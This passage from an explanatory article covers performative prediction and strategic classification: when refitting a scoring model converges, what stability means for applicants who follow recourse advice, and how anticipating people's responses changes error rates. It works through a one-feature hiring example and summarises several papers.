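| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.435 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.383 | 0.126 |
| Eventually | 0.385 | alternates between 1/6 and 1/3 |

At a = 6, a large weight makes everyone raise x a lot, so the refit gives x little weight. Then hardly anyone raises x, so it becomes informative again and the weight goes back up.

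If the weights alternate between w and v, then w(2 + a²v²) = 1 and v(2 + a²w²) = 1. Because w and v differ, subtracting one equation from the other gives wv = 2/a², and substituting that back gives w + v = ½. Two different numbers that add up to ½ have a product below 1/16, so the weights can alternate only if a² is greater than 32, and otherwise they settle.

A stable model also exists at a = 6, with a weight of about 0.243, but full refitting never reaches it. Each time the alternation returns to the weight 1/3, the employer's average squared error is 1, the same as if it predicted a skill of 0 for everyone. With the stable weight, the error would be 0.76.

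The advice applicants get overstates their gain at one weight and understates it at the other. When the weight is 1/3, they raise x by 2 and expect to gain 2/3 of a point, but they gain only 1/3 after the model is refitted. When the weight is 1/6, they raise x by 1 and expect to gain 1/6 of a point, but they gain 1/3 after the refit.

### When refitting converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which refitting always settles. It uses three constants:

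- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the model's weights change. If γ is above 0, the loss is strongly convex.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the weights or the data change.
- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the weights move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that cases have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

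If ε is less than γ/β, repeated refitting converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Two models a distance d apart produce data at most εd apart, so the slopes of the losses minimized in the next refit differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, the refitted models are at most (βε/γ)·d apart, which is less than d. If βε/γ is ½, ten refits bring the model about a thousand times closer to the stable one.

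The theorem fails if we drop any of the conditions. For example, take the loss β·y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y always equal ε times the deployed θ. This loss is linear in θ, so γ is 0. From any starting point except 0, refitting jumps between 1 and −1 forever, for any ε > 0.

A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), points out that refitting is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. It can still settle in such cases. With one feature, x has no upper limit, so no finite β exists and the theorem's conditions fail, yet the weights settle for any a up to about 5.6.

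Perdomo and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining on 18,357 records from a credit-scoring dataset. People could change three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and these changes never affected whether they defaulted. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the one-feature case at a = 6, an employer that pools data from the last two rounds settles at 0.243 instead of alternating.

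The stable model may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly enough, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can be far apart in general. At a = 2 the gap is small. The optimal weight of 0.341 has an error of 0.605, compared with 0.615 for the stable weight.

### What stability promises a person

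Refitting a stable model doesn't change it, so a profile that it accepts stays accepted. Performative validity requires only that the profile stay accepted after one refit. Neither stability nor performative validity means that the effort of making the recommended changes was worthwhile.

The one-feature case shows this if the employer's model includes an intercept, a constant added to every score. Suppose a = 2. The first model is ½x, so everyone raises x by 1. Average skill hasn't changed and x still tracks skill equally well, so refitting gives ½x − ½, and everyone's score returns to where it started. For an applicant who moved from x = −1 to x = 0, the first model predicted a skill of 0, but the new model predicts −0.5, the same as before she made the change. If she had not made the effort, she would now get −1.

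From then on, the model is stable. It is also optimal, since no model that uses x can have a smaller error. Yet everyone spends effort on a change that gains them nothing, and anyone who stopped alone would be worse off.

The cancellation is exact only because everyone raises x by the same amount. If only a random half of the applicants raise x, the gap between the two halves makes x a noisier sign of skill. The slope then follows the earlier formula with a/2 in place of a, so at a = 12 it alternates between 1/3 and 1/6 even with an intercept.

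Stability also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it gives no protection against a recession or a cut-off that rises as more people compete. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated many people seeking a favourable decision over 50 time steps and measured how often those who followed the advice received one. The advice was rarely reliable across nine versions of the simulation.

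### Designing the model and the advice together

So far the employer has only reacted to what people did. In Avasarala and colleagues' setup, the organisation chooses its model and advice together, using a causal model of what each recommended change does. The scoring model is linear, with weights w. The organisation advises each person to take the action that best balances a higher score against its cost. The cost grows with the square of the change, divided by a strength κ, which plays the same role as a in the one-feature case.

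They prove that refitting converges if

κ < γ/(βΛ),

where Λ is larger when actions are cheap and when their effects spread strongly to other features and to the outcome. Causal links between features therefore make convergence harder to guarantee. Under the same condition, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

They tested this on two loan datasets, one simulated from causal equations for seven variables, including income, education and savings, and one describing 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the simulated data, full refitting converged quickly when the strength κ was small but never settled when it was 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwan data, it converged within a few rounds at every strength. A more cautious version moves the weights one small step per round instead of refitting completely. Its steps kept shrinking on both datasets, although it didn't always reach the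 researchers' stopping point.

The theorem has almost no bearing on these results. With the constants estimated from the experiments, it guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 10⁻⁸, which is hundreds of millions of times weaker than strengths at which refitting failed. The guaranteed range is this narrow because β has to cover the worst case in the data.

The failures at high strengths may also be due more to the form of the model than to lending. The model has no intercept. Because the recommended action is the same for everyone, an intercept would absorb the whole shift in a single refit, whatever the strength, as in the one-feature case. Each person's score would then rise by exactly as much as the action raised the real outcome, so gaming would not raise the score.

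The outcomes in these tests are artificial too. Nobody in the Taiwan data acted on advice, and the target score came from another model fitted to the same features. That score is the estimated probability of default, yet people in the simulation try to raise it. The simulated loan score, as the paper defines it, generally falls as income and savings rise. These problems don't affect the convergence proof, but they make the experiments poor evidence about whether real borrowers would improve.

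### Retraining as an experiment

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) argues that people's responses to a model can make later models better, because when people change a feature on purpose, the organisation sees whether the outcome changes too. In its example, a university finds that school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, applicants rent them for the visit day, so cars predict success less well and the next formula relies on them less. If it rewards grades, applicants study and do better at university, which confirms that grades matter.

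Bechavod and colleagues model the outcome as a weighted sum of the features plus noise, where some of the weights are zero. Each person changes the one feature that raises the score most for its cost. The organisation periodically refits by least squares on all the data it has collected. They prove that the organisation's estimates of the weights become accurate for every feature that enough people have changed.

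Refitting can get stuck on the wrong weights because the data don't reveal the effect of a feature that nobody changes. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the outcome per unit and another adds 2, everyone starts with both at zero, and the first model puts more weight on the weaker feature. Everyone changes only that one. The other stays at zero in the data, so a common rule for choosing among equally good fits gives it a weight of zero. Nobody ever changes it, although each unit would add twice as much to the outcome. The researchers solve this by putting a large weight on directions that the data have not yet covered, and they prove that this eventually reveals every feature's true weight.

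This benefits the organisation but disadvantages people in the early rounds. Some of them work to change a feature only because the organisation doesn't yet know whether it affects the outcome, and if the feature turns out not to matter, their effort doesn't count under the next model. The organisation also has to observe everyone's real outcome, whereas a lender sees repayment only from people it lends to.

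The theorem doesn't cover the hiring example either, because it assumes that the noise in the outcome is unrelated to the features. That assumption holds for a proxy such as the car but not for an effect such as online activity. Activity carries information about skill that training doesn't. If applicants raise their activity by varying amounts unrelated to their skill, the refitted weight on activity falls, as it did after the noise shift, but it never reaches zero.

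*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* shows that designing a scoring rule that makes people improve is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Suppose an organisation had a procedure that always found such a rule whenever one exists. It could use the procedure to work out the direction of every causal link among its variables. For a link between A and B, it would treat B as the outcome and A as the only thing people can easily change. If the procedure finds a rule that improves B, then A causes B, and if it finds none, B causes A.

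According to the same paper, a rule should not be judged only by the features it uses. The paper uses the three equations of the hiring example, with an employer who scores applicants on online activity alone. If people find it easier to post code once they have studied, the easiest way to raise activity includes some training, so skill rises even though the rule ignores training.

An organisation can also learn from the results of its own advice. *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* (Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which people arrive one after another and the organisation learns, after a delay, whether earlier advice improved the real outcome. The paper's methods use this feedback to choose advice for the next person, though the first people still receive advice before any feedback is available. In the experiments, the methods' advice led to improvement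 for more people than advice from existing methods did.

### More errors, even when people improve

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove that advising people to move to the nearest accepted profile raises the error rate of the best possible classifier, even if everyone who follows the advice truly improves. The advice moves people from profiles where the outcome is fairly certain to the decision boundary, where both outcomes are equally likely.

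We can check this in the hiring example, where the employer initially misjudges about 17% of applicants. If every rejected applicant takes just enough training to reach the cut-off, the employer accepts them all, but each has only a 50% chance of being qualified, so the share it misjudges rises to 33%. If they raise their activity instead, it rises to 50%. Refitting doesn't help in the training case, because no rule can do better on people who are equally likely to be qualified or unqualified.

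However, the training advice also raises the share of applicants who are qualified from 50% to 67%. The employer makes more mistakes because it now hires people it is unsure about, many of whom are more skilled than they were. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial, but their measure doesn't count that gain in skill.

They also consider an organisation that anticipates the response. If people act only when the boundary is within a certain distance, the organisation can raise the boundary by that distance. It then accepts exactly the people it would have accepted without giving advice. If nobody's real outcome changes, the advice only makes some people spend effort, as with the intercept. If people do improve, some have to become better risks before they are accepted, so the error rate can fall.

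The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On census data, with the nearest-profile method, the error of logistic regression rose from 21% to 30%, and that of five neural networks rose from about 16% to between 27% and 38%. The error of gradient-boosted trees fell from 15% to 5%. Nobody in the data had acted on a recommendation, so a separate model supplied the outcomes after the change.

### Rules that anticipate the response

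An organisation that expects people to respond to its rule can set the cut-off high enough to move them past the region where the correct classification is in doubt. Góis, Hegde and colleagues prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) that a rule that uses only causes can then avoid all errors.

Suppose skill equals training plus a hidden term between −1 and 1, and anyone with a skill of at least 0 is qualified. Then everyone with training of at least 1 is qualified, and no one below −1 is. If the employer requires training of 1 and applicants are willing to gain at least two points, everyone between −1 and 1 moves up to 1 and is then qualified. Anyone unwilling to gain enough to reach 1 is below −1 and unqualified. The employer therefore classifies everyone correctly, and would still do so if applicants became willing to gain more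 training.

Refitting wouldn't reject anyone who made the effort, because the data would show that everyone at 1 is qualified. But it might lower the cut-off, because nobody has a score just below 1 after people respond, and a cut-off of 0 would fit the data equally well. That lower cut-off would send the next applicants back into the region of doubt.

The proof works only if the hidden noise term has a limited range. In the original hiring example the noise is unbounded, so no training score guarantees that an applicant is qualified. For such cases, Góis and colleagues show only that a causes-only model's loss stays bounded after people respond, while the loss of a model trained on all features before people respond can grow without limit.

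A demanding rule also requires more effort from applicants, including those who were already qualified. Someone with a training score of −0.5 and a hidden term of 0.9 doesn't need a course, but she still has to gain 1.5 points. Góis and colleagues prove that people who care only about being accepted are worse off under a rule that anticipates their responses. People can be better off if being wrongly accepted hurts them later, as when a borrower defaults and loses a home. Suppose being accepted is worth 1, the new rule requires 0.05 more effort on average, 10% of people switch from gaming to real improvement, and another 10% lose an acceptance they weren't qualified for. People then gain overall if the harm from a wrong acceptance is greater than (0.05 + 0.10)/0.20 = 0.75.

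These results come from theory and simulation. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, reports a field experiment in Kenya on scoring rules that anticipate manipulation. The researchers recorded people's phone use with an app and paid them to change particular habits, to learn how hard each habit was to change. They then built scoring rules that accounted for this difficulty. These rules predicted better than ordinary ones when people knew the rule and had a reason to beat it. The experiment did not follow a model through years of refitting or measure whether anyone's circumstances improved.
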